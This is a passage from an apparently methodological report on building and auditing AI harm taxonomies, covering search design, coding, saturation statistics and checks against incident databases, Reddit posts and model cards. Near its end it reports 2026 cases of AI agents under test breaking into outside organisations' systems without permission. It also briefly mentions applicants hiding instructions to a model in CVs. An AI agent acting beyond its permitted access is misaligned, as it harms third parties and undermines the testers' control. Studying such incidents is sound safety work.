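The search by Shelby and colleagues ended four months before ChatGPT appeared, and their conference paper came out nine months after it. By then millions of people were using a chatbot released too late for any research in the corpus to cover. Shelby and colleagues updated some of the text for the 2023 version, which mentions sexual imagery made with generative AI without the subject's consent and cites a few works from that year, but the corpus is still the 172 texts from the 2022 search. They say that their findings reflect a particular period and that researchers have since refined some concepts.

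Some of the paper's material on language models was older than the search. For example, the line about artists' incomes comes from the 2022 paper by Weidinger and colleagues, which followed their 2021 report, so readers in August 2023 were seeing a forecast about two years old.

The MIT AI Risk Repository team searched databases 16 months after ChatGPT's release, late enough to include frameworks written about it. Later additions still lagged behind publication. Of the nine frameworks added in December 2025, four dated from 2025, four from 2024 and one from 2023. The oldest was the UK discussion paper written for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. It was already public when the team ran its search, but the repository didn't include it until about two years after the summit. When the journal version appeared in March 2026, the original database search was almost two years old.

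Uuk and colleagues were faster. They tested their search terms in May 2024 and published before the end of that year, partly because they based the first version on a quick reading and left thorough coding for later.

These delays can also work against documented harms. Researchers can publish an anticipated risk before anyone builds the system, as Weidinger and colleagues did for several uses of language models, but they can document a harm from that system only after it has happened and they have studied it. A literature review is therefore especially likely to miss the newest documented harms, and its taxonomy may include a forecast about a system before any record of what the system did.

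### A checklist for writing or auditing a search

Shelby and colleagues followed PRISMA-ScR, a checklist of what to report in a scoping review. The points below cover what a search for AI harms tends to miss.

- Publish the exact search terms, the databases, the parts of each record searched and the date of the last search. An auditor should be able to repeat the search and get similar results.
- Include "risk", "hazard", "threat", "misuse" and "failure" as well as "harm". Test each word separately, and record how many relevant texts it adds and not only what share of its results are relevant.
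- Use several names for the technology, including "AI", "machine learning", "language model" and whatever name has become common recently.
- Before searching, choose about ten texts that the search ought to find. Some should describe documented harms and others anticipated risks, and they should come from different disciplines. If one is missing, find out whether the database, the search terms or the screening lost it.
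- Search at least one index outside computing. For misuse and weapons, that means security research as well as law.
- Count the texts lost at each stage and give the number for each reason. If a program ranked the records, state how many nobody read.
- Keep a list of documents excluded for covering only one risk or one sector. Compare their subjects with the finished taxonomy, since a missing subject may need a category even if the document does not qualify as a source.
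- State which languages the review covers, and ask readers of other languages to name important documents that it would miss.
- Ask people who do not appear in the corpus, such as security analysts, complaint handlers and advocacy groups. Report whom you asked and what they added.
- Repeat the search shortly before publication. Print its date next to the taxonomy, together with any important systems released since then.
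- When auditing someone else's taxonomy, pick three risks that it lacks and find a text on each that was public before the search ended. Then work out which word, database or rule kept that text out.

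## Step three: turning sources into categories

The texts in a corpus often describe the same harm in different terms. Reviewers have to decide which descriptions refer to the same harm, which harms deserve a category, and what to call each category. A harm that several texts mention can still end up without its own category.

### Coding and grouping

Shelby and colleagues used thematic analysis, in which researchers sort codes into themes, then reread the coded passages and adjust the themes until they fit. They chose Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke's reflexive version, which accepts that researchers' standpoints influence how they interpret a text. A different team could therefore draw different themes from the same 172 texts without making a mistake.

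The team coded the whole corpus before settling on category names, then clustered the codes by the context in which authors mentioned them. For example, online stalking and the sharing of explicit images without consent first went into a cluster called "hate, harassment, and violence", but in the final taxonomy they come under "technology-facilitated violence", a term already established in other research. The team repeated the clustering three times and kept the number of main categories manageable.

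This process reduced 169 initial codes to 20 sub-types:

| Theme | Initial codes | Final sub-types | Codes per sub-type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representational | 14 | 6 | 2.3 |
| Allocative | 11 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Quality-of-service | 10 | 3 | 3.3 |
| Interpersonal | 66 | 4 | 16.5 |
| Societal | 68 | 5 | 13.6 |

Representational, allocative and quality-of-service harms were already standard types in research on fair machine learning. Shelby and colleagues adopted these types and fitted their own codes underneath. They judged that their 14 representational codes matched an existing taxonomy of harms from image tagging, and took its six sub-types. If every team instead invented its own name for demeaning stereotypes, findings would be hard to compare and practitioners would have to learn a new vocabulary for each paper.

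Anchoring also affects how much detail each area gets. The three established themes have about one sub-type for every three codes, while the other two have about one for every 15. The team didn't necessarily lose anything important, because the number of codes depends on how finely coders split them, and some of the 66 interpersonal codes may have been near-synonyms.

Some distinct harms became part of larger entries, though. The use of algorithmic systems as "weapons of war" is mentioned in a phrase under political and civic harms, in a passage that also covers election interference, wrongful arrest and errors in court transcripts. The table's example for that sub-type is about bots that spread propaganda. "Flash crashes", in which automated financial systems fail at scale, are mentioned in a phrase under macro socio-economic harms, after labour exploitation and unemployment. Someone who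 reads only the sub-types' names and examples would not learn that the corpus mentioned either harm.

### Why familiar harms do well

Naming clusters after the most-cited term, as Shelby and colleagues did, favours harms that already have a name. If 30 papers use the same name for a harm, a reviewer can put all 30 passages under one code. A harm without a name may appear in just as many papers, but each author describes it differently, so the reviewer may end up with several small codes that look unimportant. New harms are at a further disadvantage because few authors have had time to write about them.

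How often a harm appears in the literature is good evidence of where computing researchers agree, which was one of the team's questions, but it doesn't reliably show what could go wrong with a product.

The number of sources did not always decide whether a harm got its own entry. One of the six representational sub-types, "alienating social groups", covers image-tagging systems that ignore how someone's membership of a group matters to a picture. The team inherited this sub-type from the image-tagging taxonomy and kept it as a separate entry, although it found no other work in its corpus that described it. The phrases on weapons of war and flash crashes also rest on one source each, but neither harm has its own entry. An anticipated risk would therefore be unlikely to get an entry if few computing papers mention it and no standard list includes it.

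### Starting from someone else's taxonomy

Slattery and colleagues also started from existing categories, but they changed them whenever the material did not fit. They used best-fit framework synthesis, a method that health researchers use to build quickly on earlier work. *A worked example of "best fit" framework synthesis*, for example, reviewed people's views on taking medicines to prevent disease. It used the themes of a published model of women's attitudes to vitamins and minerals as its first set of codes, although the model did not match the topic entirely.

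The method has five steps:

1. Choose a published framework that roughly fits the topic.
2. Code the extracted material against its categories.
3. Set aside whatever does not fit, and look for themes in it.
4. Add, split, rename or merge categories to accommodate those themes.
5. Repeat until the framework can code the relevant material.

The health review protocol *Delivering screening programmes in primary care* allows reviewers to combine several published models into the starting framework and remove concepts that prove redundant.

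The MIT team chose the 2022 taxonomy of language model risks by Weidinger and others. The taxonomy and its companion papers were among the most cited in the collection, its categories were among the most comprehensive, and Weidinger and colleagues had revised it over several publications. It contained 20 risks in six areas, with ten of the risks labeled as observed and ten as anticipated.

One researcher first coded 100 risks against this list. The team then added a seventh area for AI systems that are unsafe, fail or have technical limitations, and a subcategory for attacks on AI systems, because these risks most often failed to fit. It also added subcategories for competitive pressure between developers and for governance failure. After another 100 risks, the team reworded several categories that applied only to language models. After the researcher coded the remaining 577, the team split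 an entry that had mixed how AI systems behave, such as pursuing goals that conflict with their users', with what they are capable of, such as obtaining weapons.

In the March 2025 edition, the new domain on system safety, failures and limitations is the largest of the seven, with 26% of the coded risks. The new subdomains for security vulnerabilities, governance failure and competitive dynamics contain another 7%, 4% and 1%. About 38% of the coded risks therefore fall into categories that were not in the starting list.

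Scope explains this gap better than a bias towards documented harms does, since half the starting list consisted of anticipated risks. Weidinger and others had written about language models, and their original 2021 report excluded risks that depended on distant capabilities. But the new domain isn't mainly about distant risks. Its largest subdomain, with 9% of all coded risks, covers incapable or unreliable systems. Systems pursuing their own goals account for 7% and dangerous capabilities for 4%. The starting list had no general category for ordinary malfunctions or for loss of control.

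The final taxonomy does not carry over the "observed" and "anticipated" labels, so users can't filter its subdomains by them. The team did code whether each risk arises before or after deployment, but that is a different distinction, since a disaster nobody has yet seen could still be a post-deployment risk.

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that a starting framework creates a particular "lens". Theirs clearly influenced their taxonomy, since six of the seven domains match its six areas, in the same order. If they had started from a catalogue of catastrophic risks, everyday discrimination might have been the category they added later.

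A builder can test how much the starting list affects a harm taxonomy by coding the same risks twice, from two different lists, and comparing the categories. A category that appears in both results depends less on the choice of list. *Impact of economic recessions on healthcare workers and their crises' responses*, a protocol for another health review, describes a similar test of whether the resulting model changes when reviewers use evidence only from high-income countries, or only from poorer ones.

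### One category each, and what is left over

The MIT team assigned each risk to the single most relevant subdomain, though it describes the domains as overlapping. Disinformation made with AI, for instance, could go under either misinformation or malicious use. Counting each risk once keeps the percentages simple but makes some topics look smaller than they are. Only 4% of the coded risks are under misinformation, partly because deliberate campaigns belong to a subdomain of malicious use that holds 6%. Readers looking for all the risks involving false information have to search both.

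Slattery and colleagues had one person extract each risk from its source and another code it, with team discussion where needed. They recognise that this leaves room for error and subjective judgement. Having a second person independently code a sample would show how often two people categorise the same risk differently. Builders who allow a secondary category can record overlaps and still count risks by their primary category.

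The team coded 1,409 of the 1,612 risks in the March 2025 edition (87%) by domain, leaving 203 without one. In its separate classification by cause, the team left 222 risks uncoded because 135 contained too little information and 87 did not meet its definition of a risk. If the same 87 were excluded from the domain coding, the remaining 116 were either too vague or described something that none of the 24 subdomains covers. Only risks outside the subdomains could reveal a missing category, so a builder should separate them from the vague entries.

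The 87% figure also makes the starting list look slightly better than it is, because the collection includes the 2022 taxonomy itself and two related papers with the same lead author. The risks in these sources naturally fit categories derived from them.

### Why saturation is not completeness

When Shelby and colleagues reached saturation, the texts they were finding had become repetitive, but a rarely mentioned harm can be missing from a large corpus by chance.

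Suppose a share *p* of the texts in a literature mentions a certain harm, and reviewers draw *n* texts from that literature independently. The probability that none of them mentions the harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 172 texts and *p* = 1%, this is 0.99¹⁷², or about 18%.

| Share of texts that mention the harm | Chance that 172 texts all miss it | Texts needed for a 95% chance of at least one mention |
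|---|---|---|
| 5% | Less than 0.1% | 59 |
| 2% | 3% | 149 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 84% | 2,995 |
| 0% | 100% | No number is enough |

A review of this size will almost certainly find a harm mentioned in 5% of texts. If the literature also contains 20 harms that are each mentioned in only 1% of texts, the review will miss three or four of them on average.

A lull in new codes is weak evidence that reviewers have found all the harms in the literature. Suppose they stop once ten texts in a row have added nothing. If an undiscovered harm appears in 1% of texts, there is about a 90% chance that none of the ten mentions it. The evidence is even weaker if reviewers keep reading until such a run appears, because a long enough search will eventually produce one by chance.

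Broad themes also reach saturation sooner than narrow codes. Once a taxonomy has a theme called "societal harms", almost any large-scale problem can go into it, so reviewers may stop finding new themes while they are still finding new harms. Reviewers who report saturation should therefore specify whether they mean saturation of themes, sub-types or codes.

The formula assumes that each text is an independent draw, and citation searching breaks that assumption. At least half the texts in Shelby and colleagues' corpus came from following citations and searching selected organisations. A paper tends to cite work on its own subject, so if it doesn't mention a harm, the papers it cites probably don't either. Adding those papers therefore improves the chance of finding the harm by less than the formula predicts. In an extreme case, the 172 texts might form 43 groups of four, with every text in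 a group mentioning the same harms. The corpus would then be equivalent to only 43 independent texts, and the chance of missing a harm with *p* = 1% would rise from 18% to 65%.

Citation searching can still be worthwhile because it may lead beyond the original literature, as it led Shelby and colleagues to work in sociology. The value of *p* depends on the pool of texts, and a harm that is almost absent from computing research may be common in another field. If 30% of papers in a security journal cover it, the chance that none of ten independent papers from that journal does is only about 3%. Reviewers who have reached saturation in one field will often learn more from ten papers in another than from a hundred more in the first.

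The MIT taxonomy had 23 subdomains when its team considered it complete for the 777 risks then in the database. The team later added a 24th, on risks from several AI systems interacting. In the March 2025 edition, only three documents were coded under it, and all three had joined the collection after the original search. The count may be low partly because coders could not have assigned earlier risks to a subdomain that did not yet exist. A builder who adds a category late should recheck the older material against it.

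The arithmetic is the same for documented and anticipated harms. An injury reported only to a complaints office has a *p* of zero in the research literature, as does a future risk that no researcher has considered.

### How a finished list affects its users

Shelby and colleagues describe a paradox in their work. A taxonomy makes analysis more systematic and less dependent on the ideas of whoever happens to be at "the decision-making table", but it can also hinder practitioners' imagination.

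A team building a tool to rank job applicants would find opportunity loss on the list and check whether the tool wrongly rejects women or Black applicants, which is a worthwhile check. But none of the 20 sub-types deals with people deceiving the system, so the team might never ask what happens if applicants hide instructions to the model in their CVs. Without a list, somebody might have raised that question in a brainstorming session, though the team might also have overlooked discrimination.

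Shelby and colleagues present this as a concern but did not measure the effect. A builder could measure it by giving two groups of practitioners the same product description but only one group the taxonomy. Comparing the harms each group names, especially those outside the taxonomy, would show whether the taxonomy prompts more ideas than it suppresses. Until someone runs such a test, teams can take the easy precaution of writing down their own ideas before they open the taxonomy. They can then use it to find what they missed, and keep any ideas that match no entry.

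Shelby and colleagues say people anticipate harms best when they consider who will use a system, where, and which communities it will affect. They also suggest looking at how known harms lead to one another. For example, when a speech recogniser fails for speakers of some dialects, those speakers do extra work to correct it. They may also lose job opportunities if employers use the tool to screen applicants.

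A taxonomy can leave room for new harms by including an "other" category, but only if people read what goes into it. The MIT classification by cause has an "other" option for who caused a risk (20% of risks), whether it was intentional (31%) and when it arises (25%). At first the coders wanted to separate ambiguous descriptions from causes that were neither human nor AI. They later merged the two to simplify the scheme, so a high count for "other" is now weak evidence that an option is missing.

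A log of uncoded items avoids this problem. In *Development of the ECLIPSE model of meaningful outcome domains*, a review of what matters to people after a lower limb amputation, researchers collected the codes that did not fit their starting framework in a separate file and ran a second thematic analysis on them. A builder of a harm taxonomy can do the same, keeping the original wording, the source, the date and the reason the item did not fit. The reason determines what to do next:

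| Why the item did not fit | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Too vague to classify | "AI becomes dangerous" | Look for a fuller account in the source |
| Fits two categories | AI-made disinformation | Choose one and record the other; redraw the boundary if this happens often |
| Fits none | Failures that spread between interacting AI systems | Collect similar items and consider a new category |

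Suggestions from outsiders can also reveal missing categories, and the MIT team screens those it receives about every three months.

Every revision needs a date and a record of what changed. The appendix to the MIT paper sets out successive versions of the taxonomy. The second version had a separate entry for lethal autonomous weapons, but the third did not, and the final taxonomy includes them as an example under "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm". A reader who saw only the latest category names might conclude that the team had never considered these weapons. With the earlier version, the reader can find where they went and judge whether they should have kept their own entry.

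## Checking a finished taxonomy against incidents and other sources

A builder can test a finished taxonomy on material that the review did not use. Records of AI incidents are the usual choice, because they describe events instead of researchers' expectations. An incident that fits no category reveals a gap, but a category without incidents is harder to interpret, since the harm may be rare, hidden, slow or still to come. To choose between these explanations, the builder has to know how the records were compiled.

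### How incident databases collect cases

Researchers commonly draw on three public collections. One is the AI Incident Database, which takes reports from contributors, has volunteer editors review them, and groups all coverage of one event under a single incident number. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) counted 869 incidents in January 2025, drawn from 4,406 media reports, about five per incident.

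The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository is also edited by hand. Li and colleagues quote its definition of an incident, which requires "a sudden known or unknown event" that becomes public and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis.

*Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor as using language models to catalogue cases from news outlets around the world.

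| Collection | Who or what selects the cases | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Contributors and volunteer editors | 869 incidents in January 2025 |
| AIAAIC | Editors, from media coverage | Over 2,200 incidents, according to Golpayegani and colleagues |
| OECD monitor | Software, from global news | Over 17,000 incidents, according to Rowe and colleagues |

The OECD monitor is the largest because it has a broader definition and needs no editor to approve each case, not because it has found more harm than the others. Li and colleagues left it out of their study for both reasons.

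A database's published size can also be a count of reports rather than incidents. Slattery and colleagues wrote that the AI Incident Database held over 3,000 "real-world instances", which is much closer to its number of news reports than to the 869 incidents counted in January 2025. Anyone who divides one database's count by another's should first check that both figures count incidents.

### What press coverage favours

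A harm enters one of these databases only after someone notices it and connects it to an AI system, a journalist hears about it and decides to cover it, and an editor or a program accepts the story as an incident. Sudden events with an obvious cause and an identifiable victim, such as a fake video call that persuades an employee to transfer money, pass these stages most easily.

Incident databases cover slow and diffuse harms poorly. The two hand-edited databases define an incident as a single event, so Li and colleagues expect them to miss harms that build up over months or years, such as global warming or a decline in people's critical thinking. Diffuse harms are hard for any one person to notice. If a hiring tool slightly lowers the chances of thousands of applicants, each of them sees an ordinary rejection and has nothing to tell a reporter.

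Some harms stay hidden because the people involved want them to. Employees and students who use AI against the rules usually conceal it, so such use can be common and still produce few reports. Companies also have little incentive to publish the problems they find while building and testing their products. If an engineer finds a dangerous flaw and fixes it before release, the press will probably never hear of it. Li and colleagues mention one possible remedy, a confidential incident repository that the non-profit MITRE is developing.

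Deepfake impersonations, by contrast, may get more press coverage than their frequency warrants, because they are sensational and the public understands them fairly well.

Uneven press coverage can distort comparisons between harms in an incident database. Suppose one harm occurs 100 times a year and the press covers half the cases, while another occurs 10,000 times a year and the press covers one case in 1,000. The database will contain 50 cases of the first harm and ten of the second, so the first will look five times as common although it is 100 times rarer.

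An incident is good evidence that a harm occurs, but an absence of incidents is weak evidence that it does not, and it is weaker for some harms than for others. Newspapers would report it if AI systems often caused fatal lift accidents, but they might not if AI systems often wore down people's confidence in their own judgement.

### What 499 incidents added to the literature

Li and colleagues combined the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC and kept the 499 cases in which generative AI was at fault. Two researchers trained together on a random 10% of the incidents, coded the rest independently, and settled every disagreement by discussion.

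For each incident, the coders recorded who suffered, up to two kinds of harm (the most severe, if there were more), and every failure that contributed. When a report did not make clear whether anyone had been harmed, they coded the worst case. In one report, a chatbot convinced a user to have her dog put down, and the coders assumed the decision was wrong. So even a taxonomy made entirely from recorded incidents contains some harms that the coders inferred.

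The result was 41 harms in 12 categories. Only one of the harms was new to the literature, so the incidents largely confirmed the categories that literature reviews had produced. The incidents added more information about how harm comes about and whom it affects. Malicious use, in which someone deliberately uses a system to hurt others, contributed to 198 of the 499 incidents (40%). Hallucination, in which a system presents invented information as fact, contributed to 56. The heavy use of physical and human resources to build and run these systems contributed to three.

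Most incidents also harmed people or organisations that had not used the system. The largest category, harms to autonomy, consisted mainly of impersonation, and in all but one case the victim was someone other than the user. An auditor who tests only whether a model gives its users accurate answers would miss most of these harms, because in many cases the model did what its user wanted.

These patterns depend on the technology and the period. An earlier analysis by Velázquez and others of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found that most harms were not malicious and fell on the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference from their own findings to generative AI. Some of it may come from the method, since the earlier team had a language model classify the reports while Li and colleagues read theirs.

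Incidents can add more to a taxonomy when the literature describes what ought to happen. In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) started from a taxonomy of mitigations (measures that reduce risk) that the MIT team had derived from 13 published frameworks. They gathered 9,705 news articles from all three incident collections and used a language model to extract what organisations had actually done after an incident. The model found mitigations in 6,893 of the articles.

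The researchers then had to add four categories:

- withdrawing or restricting a system
- legal and regulatory enforcement
- financial measures, such as compensation
- avoidance and denial

The new subcategories accounted for 9,629 of the 23,994 labels that the model assigned, or 40%. Published frameworks mostly tell organisations how to behave well, so it is unsurprising that none of the original categories covered a company that denies responsibility. Denial probably does not belong in a list of mitigations, but the example shows how a review can miss common conduct because no author would recommend it. The 40% figure is uncertain because the researchers checked 300 of the model's classifications against their own shared judgement and did not publish an independent measure of agreement.

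### Harms that people describe themselves

Social media provides accounts of AI harms that journalists haven't selected. Rowe and colleagues collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit communities, covering January 2025 to June 2026. They used a Google language model to pick out posts about AI harms, which left about 575,000. They built their categories from these posts rather than from an existing taxonomy.

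The model extracted about 1.6 million short concepts from the posts, then merged similar ones into 43,000. The researchers ranked these by how many posts mentioned them and gave the top 20,000 to the model, which organised them into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. This procedure discards the least-mentioned concepts before the model creates any categories, so a rare harm can disappear from a social media study just as it can from a literature review.

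The filter for harm posts also made some errors. In a check of 50 posts that the model had accepted and 50 that it had rejected, the published figures imply that 35 of the accepted posts were about AI harms, and that the model had wrongly rejected one. Rowe and colleagues report that the model found 97% of harm posts, but the full collection contained about nine rejected posts for every accepted one. If 2% of all the rejected posts were about harms, as in the sample, the model found about 400,000 harm posts and missed roughly 100,000, so it found closer to 80%. One error in 50 is too little evidence for a precise estimate, but it is enough to doubt the 97%.

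Two researchers compared the result with the MIT taxonomy's 24 subdomains. The Reddit categories fully covered 13, partly covered eight, and did not cover three:

- concentration of power
- environmental harm
- the welfare and rights of AI systems

Rowe and colleagues found some posts on the missing and partly covered subjects, but too few to form categories. More than 70% of the harm posts describe something that affected the writer. People notice a wrongful account ban, but few can trace an effect on the climate to a particular AI product.

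The posts also contained details that the MIT taxonomy lacks. Delivery drivers and data labellers complained of unpredictable pay set by algorithms. Office workers described extra work after managers imposed AI tools that worked poorly. About 8,500 posts expressed grief over the loss or alteration of an AI companion. Such posts became much more common in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and at first withdrew an earlier model, and again in February 2026, when it retired that model permanently. The authors found no direct equivalent to this grief in any expert taxonomy they reviewed.

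Such posts appear within days of an event, so they can reveal a harm long before a journal article does. The whole analysis cost about $3,500 in computing. However, Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and the study included hypothetical harms if the writer clearly expressed distress about them. A builder should treat each subcategory as a lead and look for separate evidence before marking the harm as documented.

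### Developers, researchers and incidents compared

Rao and colleagues sorted three sources into the seven domains of the MIT taxonomy. They used the 967 risks then in the MIT repository for researchers' views and the 869 entries in the AI Incident Database for actual harms. For developers' views they used model cards, the pages where developers document the models they share on the website Hugging Face.

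Researchers downloaded 461,181 model cards in July 2024. A text search found sections on risks, limitations or similar topics in 64,116 of them (14%), but 54,448 of those sections had no real content, and most of these still held the blank template. The other 9,668 cards contained 37,401 mentions of risk, including many that developers had copied from one another's cards.

The team used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to extract and classify the developers' risks and to classify the incidents. The MIT repository's risks kept the labels that human coders had given them. The model classified each item three times, and the team kept a category if it came up at least twice. The model's labels matched the researchers' on 84% of a sample of 50 developer risks and the MIT team's on 83% of the repository's risks. Rao and colleagues publish no such figure for the incidents.

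| Domain | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity, plus system safety and failures | 81% | About 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The first row combines two domains, and its figure for researchers is what remains after subtracting the others from 100%.

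The gap between researchers and incidents is widest for socioeconomic and environmental harms, at 18% against 4%. Rao and colleagues consider the researchers' attention forward-looking, since systemic harms take longer to appear and are harder to trace. But some harms in this domain are already recorded. Electricity meters measure what a data centre uses whether or not a journalist reports a crisis, so environmental harm can be documented in a utility's accounts while it is nearly absent from an incident database.

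Malicious use and misinformation show the opposite pattern. Rao and colleagues conclude that researchers and developers overlook these harms, but the measurement may explain some of the gap. When they tested GPT-4o on the MIT repository, it put 32 risks under malicious use and 26 under misinformation that human coders had put elsewhere. Rao and colleagues judged that these were not necessarily errors, because the categories overlap. Still, each group is about 3% of the repository, and the incidents had no human labels to check GPT-4o against.

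If the model over-assigned incidents at the same rate, up to three percentage points of each incident figure would come from the change of coder. Malicious use would fall from 22% to about 19%, close to the researchers' 17%. Misinformation would fall from 13% to about 10%, still above the researchers' 6%. The model may also have missed incidents that belong in these domains, and counting them would raise both figures. Using the same coder for both sources would remove this uncertainty, and Rao and colleagues had already run GPT-4o on the repository.

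The repository's 967 risks came from documents found through the 2024 search, but the incidents run to January 2025. During that time it became easier to make convincing fake voices and videos. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation account for 15% of all the incidents, more than any other kind of malicious use. Some documents may also give the subject little space because they were written before the cases became common.

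The finding on socioeconomic harm is more reliable, because misclassification could explain the whole 14-point gap only if the model had put about 120 of the 869 incidents in the wrong domain, all in the same direction.

### Does the review favour documented harms?

The March 2025 edition of the MIT repository, with 65 documents, allows a test of both parts of the charge, coverage and weight.

Slattery and colleagues found one of the 24 subdomains, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values," in 48% of the documents. It accounts for under 1% of incidents in the analysis by Rao and colleagues. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of documents and the second is a share of events. The subdomain's share of individual risks in the literature, 7%, is a better match for the incident figure, and it is still at least seven times as large.

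It also received more space than some well-documented harms:

| Subdomain | Share of documents | Share of listed risks | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals | 48% | 7% | Under 1% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 40% | 5% | 15% |
| Leaks or inference of private information | 59% | 5% | 7% |
| Multi-agent risks | 5% | 3% | Not in the edition Rao and colleagues used |
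| AI welfare and rights | 3% | Under 1% | No figure |

So the charge of bias toward documented harms does not hold for this taxonomy. The MIT team did not require proof that a harm had occurred, and it did not exclude papers that reason from how a system might behave. A review that accepts such papers will include undocumented risks, and may give them more entries than widely reported harms.

The charge of bias applies more fairly to Shelby and colleagues' review, whose definition and search terms favoured harms from deployed systems. Both methods are called "literature review", so the term alone does not show whether a taxonomy has this bias.

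Frameworks also cover some undocumented risks much more than others. Many mention AI systems with goals of their own, which researchers have studied for years, but few mention multi-agent risks or AI welfare. A lack of documented harm therefore cannot be the only reason a subject gets little coverage. The subject may also be new, few groups may study it, or writers of general frameworks may not consider it a risk.

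The incident figure is also somewhat uncertain. News reports usually describe what a system did, but coders using this subdomain must judge whether the system was pursuing a goal. If a trading program loses money in an odd way, a coder may reasonably call it a malfunction. The figure of under 1% covers only the incidents that one model identified from press reports, so the number that involved such behaviour could be higher.

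### Why shares of mentions do not measure importance

A harm may receive a large share of mentions because it is frequent or serious, or because it is easy to write about. Entries also multiply in different ways in different sources.

Developers on Hugging Face copy text between model cards, and 96% of the risk sections were exact duplicates of others. Rao and colleagues kept the duplicates in their comparison to show how often developers mention each risk, so a warning about bias on a popular model can count again for every model derived from it. Discrimination and toxicity made up 44% of mentions partly because of this repetition. The figure is therefore a better measure of what readers of model cards will see than of what developers independently worry about.

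In the MIT repository, one detailed paper can contribute more entries than several brief ones. Multi-agent risks make up 3% of the coded risks but come from only three documents, or roughly 14 risks each. The 31 documents on AI systems pursuing their own goals supply about three each. The two subjects therefore look much closer when compared by entries than by documents, and neither count measures which would do more damage.

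Incident counts don't measure severity. Rao and colleagues mention a warehouse robot that ruptured a can of bear spray and injured workers, and an image search for "CEO" in which the first woman was a Barbie doll. The database counts each as one incident, as it would a disaster that killed thousands.

User frustration is by far the largest category on Reddit. Rowe and colleagues assigned it to 45% of the harm posts, but they allowed several categories per post, and almost anyone complaining of another harm is also frustrated. They consider much of the category to be routine product complaints and a low priority for policymakers.

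A risk manager normally multiplies how often a harm happens by how bad it is. Counts of mentions don't reliably estimate either quantity. They can estimate frequency if people report a similar share of cases for every harm being compared. The comparison of slow and sudden harms shows that this is seldom true. Counts also provide almost no evidence about the severity of an event that has not happened. A builder can still publish them if the column heading describes what was counted, such as "documents mentioning this risk".

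### Looking back at anticipated risks

Researchers can also test an old taxonomy against later records. For example, they can check which of the language model harms that Weidinger and colleagues anticipated in 2021 and 2022 have since been documented.

| What they foresaw | What later records contain | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and targeted manipulation | 15% of the incidents classified by Rao and colleagues | How many cases involved a language model |
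| Material harm from false legal information | Court sanctions for invented citations, including a US$31,000 fine for a California firm, reported by Popchanovska and colleagues | How often false information harms people who never reach a court |
| Help with writing code for cyberattacks | A separate Reddit subcategory for AI-assisted malware in Rowe and colleagues | Which posts describe events and which describe fears |
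| Users who come to rely on humanlike systems | Reddit posts about addiction, dependence and grief | How many users it affects, and how badly |
| Damage to creative work | Disputes over copyright and undisclosed AI art in Li and colleagues | Whether artists' incomes have fallen as a result |

The second forecast is the most clearly confirmed, because each step from the invented citation to the penalty is on record. A taxonomy published today should mark that risk as observed.

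Fraud with AI is clearly documented, but the fraud entry needs more care because many of the cases in Li and colleagues involve faked voices, images or videos. In that study, malicious use was the most common failure for every type of output except text, where hallucination was common. The cases therefore confirm that generative AI helps fraudsters, but not that language models, the subject of the original forecast, contribute as much as predicted. Anyone who copies the entry into a taxonomy of language model harms should look for cases in which the text itself deceived the victim.

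Creative work remains the weakest of the five. Li and colleagues recorded copyright violations but did not code the long-term devaluation of artists that might follow, because that would have been speculation. An economist could test for this devaluation with income data, but an incident database would probably never show whether it had happened.

Broad forecasts are easy to confirm. Among millions of users, somebody will sooner or later use a model for fraud, so one case justifies changing the harm's label but is little evidence that the forecasters were good at predicting. To judge that, a reader would also need to know how often they expected each harm, and Weidinger and colleagues did not give likelihoods.

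A retrospective check also covers only the harms that forecasters wrote down, not the ones they missed. Incidents showed that a flood of AI-written stories had forced magazines to close their submission portals, and Reddit posts showed that people grieved when a chatbot was retired. Both harms came from ordinary use by large numbers of people, so laboratory tests would probably not have revealed them, and a reviewer in 2021 would have found few papers that described them.

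### Agents that entered other organisations' systems

In 2026, AI agents under test entered outside organisations' systems without permission. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examines one case, in which about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face in July. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations in tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

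Before these events, a reviewer who included only documented harms could have left out unauthorised break-ins by AI agents, but that category now has cases. These cases are still far from permanent loss of control, because an agent can act outside its permission while people can still stop it. A builder should record these events as unauthorised break-ins and keep permanent loss of control as a separate, anticipated risk.

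The incident databases' definitions do not exclude these cases just because they occurred in testing. Under the OECD definitions, a break-in during development would be an incident if it harmed property or violated rights, and a hazard if it only could have done so. The AIAAIC definition requires a disruption or loss that becomes public. These cases became public because companies disclosed them, so an earlier case that a company did not disclose could have gone unrecorded.

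The choice of category is less straightforward. Several subdomains of the MIT taxonomy could apply:

| Subdomain | Reason to choose it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm | The agents broke into computer systems | It belongs to the domain for malicious actors, meaning people who misuse AI |
| AI pursuing its own goals | The agents went beyond what their testers had permitted | A coder has to infer a goal from behaviour |
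| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | The agents were able to break in | It describes an ability, and the agents also used it |
| Multi-agent risks | Hundreds of agents took part in the Hugging Face case | It leaves out what the agents did |

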